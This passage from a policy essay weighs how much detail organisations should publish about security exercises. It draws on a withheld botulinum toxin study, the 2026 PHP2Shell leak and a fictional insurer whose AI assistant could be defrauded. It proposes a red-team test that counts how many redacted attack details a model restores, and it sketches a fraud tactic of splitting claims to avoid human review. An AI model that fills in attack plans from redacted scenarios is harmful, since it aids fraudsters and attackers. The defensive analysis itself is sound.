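Lewis and colleagues describe a 2013 case that critics of secrecy can cite. Researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment existed, but this made it hard for other laboratories to develop one. The secrecy also kept errors in the original work from being found sooner. When other laboratories later received samples, their tests contradicted the earlier findings on how different the toxin was and on whether antitoxins worked.

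Withholding details can also make an exercise's result hard to check. In Dark Winter, outside experts could challenge the assumed transmission rate only because that number was known. If the organisers had withheld it as sensitive, the government would have had a frightening result and no easy way to question it. If an exercise influences spending or law, its organisers should therefore publish the assumptions that determine its outcome. These are usually numbers about the spread or cost of an attack and do not explain how to carry one out.

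Defenders also need warnings specific enough to act on. An insurer that reads "criminals may send many small claims to avoid human review" can start watching the total, which it wouldn't know to do from "criminals may misuse AI." The more specific warning might give somebody an idea, but a fraud group that already studies insurers has probably thought of it, and hundreds of insurers could use the advice.

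Instead of publishing a detail, a team can tell the people who can help privately. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing about biological information, argue that for some ideas, telling one key researcher achieves almost all of the benefit and avoids most of the risk. At Larkfield, the equivalent person might be an engineer at the company that supplies the assistant. This approach works when a single supplier can fix the problem for everyone, but it works badly when thousands of organisations each have to change something, because any message that reaches all of them will probably reach an attacker too.

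### The case for publishing less

The argument that the information is already public has weakened as AI has improved. An attacker with a redacted scenario used to need weeks of reading and expert help. An AI model may now shorten the reading and provide some of the expertise, as Sperisen and colleagues' findings on novice hackers suggest.

The puzzle comparison applies even to vague scenarios. If AI supplies most of the pieces, the remaining ones become more valuable, and the choice of target may be one of them. A sentence that was harmless when nobody could act on it becomes more dangerous when an agent can take it as an instruction. For this reason, Lewis and colleagues advise people to consider future hazards as well as present ones. Once a scenario is public, an organiser can't recall it when better models arrive.

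However, a model that can fill every gap in a redacted scenario might produce the same plan from a one-line request, in which case withholding the scenario protects little. Redaction is most useful when the model needs a good starting point and the full scenario would provide one.

The size of the worst case should also affect the decision. Lewis and colleagues thought the botulinum case might justify at least limited disclosure, because the toxin would be hard to turn into a weapon that killed huge numbers. They set a higher bar for a 2001 mousepox experiment, which raised the fear that somebody could create a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus. By that standard, Larkfield should be fairly open once it has made its repairs, while the organisers of a biological exercise should accept that outsiders can check less of their work.

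### The PHP leak of October 2026

In October 2026, information leaked about two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The fixes came out on 21 October, after the leak. The flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, were in real software, so the leak is only an indirect test of what would happen if a scenario leaked. It is still useful because attackers had an early hint, a valuable target and AI tools.

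The history of the flaws supports the view that AI can fill gaps. Whittaker (2026) recounts in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers found the bugs in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them, so the bugs went unfixed. Earlier in 2026, security researchers at Calif used AI to develop working attacks. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of PHP maintainers had known about the problem. Secrecy had therefore given them two years to fix it, but they had not seen the need. The Calif researchers were experts, so the episode does not show that a novice could have developed the attacks.

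*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes. The security company OffSeq saw its first attempt about 16 hours before the fixes (OffSeq, *PHP2Shell in the wild*, 2026). OffSeq was watching decoy servers that nobody could break into, so its records show what attackers tried but not whether the attack would have worked.

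SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October a laboratory in Delft had logged more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. A researcher at Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks, but on decoys set up to make success easier. Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency. At that point, there was no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation.

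That changed within days. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a suspected China-linked attacker who used AI to help take full control of 25 servers. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) puts the count at 24 firewalls and reports targets in four countries. The small difference in the count matters less than a capable attacker having succeeded while most others were apparently still trying.

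The case fits the distinction that Lewis and colleagues draw between a few sophisticated attackers and many unskilled ones. An early hint and AI tools did not immediately give everyone a reliable attack. Defenders were also hurrying to install the fixes, so we can't credit the difficulty of the attack alone. Whittaker concluded on 30 October that a wave of mass hacks had largely been averted. In December, Irei was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted.

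The effect of the leak is also difficult to separate from that of the fixes. A security update shows attackers which part of the software changed, and Arghire reports that mass activity began shortly after the updates came out. Many servers remained exposed because they were running outdated versions of PHP. To measure the harm from the leak alone, researchers would need to know which attackers had started work before 21 October and what information they had used.

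The case is somewhat reassuring about leaks of a storyline that gives only a goal or general method, since thousands of attempts with more specific information produced few confirmed successes in the first week. That reassurance doesn't extend to a document that identifies an unrepaired weakness. The case also shows that a judgment such as "nobody could exploit this" needs a review date.

### The missing evidence

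None of the cases above documents an attacker using an exercise scenario to choose or plan an attack, which would be the most direct evidence of the risk. Al-Qaeda's programme drew on warnings and scientific publications, and the PHP attackers drew on information about a real flaw. The lack of a clear case after decades of exercises is mildly reassuring, but attackers rarely list their sources, and investigators may not think to ask about a training document.

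These cases also do not show how much a redacted scenario helps someone who has a current AI model. An organiser could test this before release. Suppose Larkfield removes ten details from its scenario. It then gives a model different amounts of information, asks the model to complete the plan and has an expert count how many of the ten details the model restores. The figures below are invented.

| What the model receives | Details restored, out of ten |
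|---|---|
| One sentence on the topic | 3 |
| The proposed public version | 4 |
| An earlier, fuller draft | 8 |

The model restores three details without the scenario. The public version helps it restore one more and the draft five more, so Larkfield should not release the draft. Because a model's answers vary, Larkfield should repeat each test several times, and it should use a model that runs on its own computers. A refusal does not show that the document is safe.

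Running this test on a biological scenario outside a specialist laboratory would be reckless, because a successful answer would create the procedure the organisers wanted to keep out of circulation. Even for fraud, the result applies only to the model tested, so a company that publishes a scenario cannot know what later models will restore.

### A release procedure

Larkfield can adapt RAND's procedure without much extra work. The process should take a few hours for a tabletop about small claims, and much longer for a live test or anything involving weapons.

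1. Before writing the scenario, the organisers decide who will read each document and what those readers need to know. They choose the lowest level of detail that will do the job.
2. After the exercise, two people who did not write the material read everything meant for release. One should understand attacks, and the other should belong to the intended audience. The first looks for help to an attacker, and the second objects if a cut makes the report useless.
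3. The writer removes exact procedures, unrepaired weaknesses, real names and limits such as the $500 figure. The assumptions behind the conclusions stay in, along with a general note on what is missing.
4. The reviewers compare the public version with the slides, press release and earlier drafts, since a reader could combine them. They also check hidden text. The file of CISA's public package contains a TLP:AMBER mark as well as its TLP:CLEAR ones, which may just be left over from a template.
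5. A senior manager who did not run the exercise approves the release. If the scenario could lead to many deaths, an outside specialist must also agree.

The full version should go only to people whose tasks require it. At Larkfield, these are the facilitator, the evaluators and the staff who will fix the weaknesses. An independent critic could read it in a supervised room and publish an opinion without taking a copy. The company should keep a list of everyone with access and delete copies that nobody needs. The document becomes much harder to control once another organisation has it, a point that a member of Atanda and colleagues' expert panel made about information given to governments.

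Cutting material late can make things worse. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public quarrel over whether to release a document shows attackers which parts experts consider most dangerous. Larkfield should therefore decide what to release before it announces a publication date, and it should not describe the unpublished version as "too dangerous to release".

If the facilitator's copy leaks, Larkfield should assume that a fraud group has it and fix the weaknesses first, because it cannot recover every copy. In the first hour, the duty manager could lower the limit for automatic approval and ask someone to watch the total. Larkfield should keep the assistant's records for more than two weeks to catch fraud and help investigators. It should then privately tell its supplier and any other insurer with the same weakness what they need to fix.

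A public statement is necessary if customers are at risk or need to act. It should tell them what to do without confirming which parts of the leaked document are accurate. Demanding that websites remove the document may be worthwhile in the first few minutes, when few people have seen it. After that, a noisy demand is likely to attract more readers, and the staff who would pursue it will be more useful checking last week's claims.
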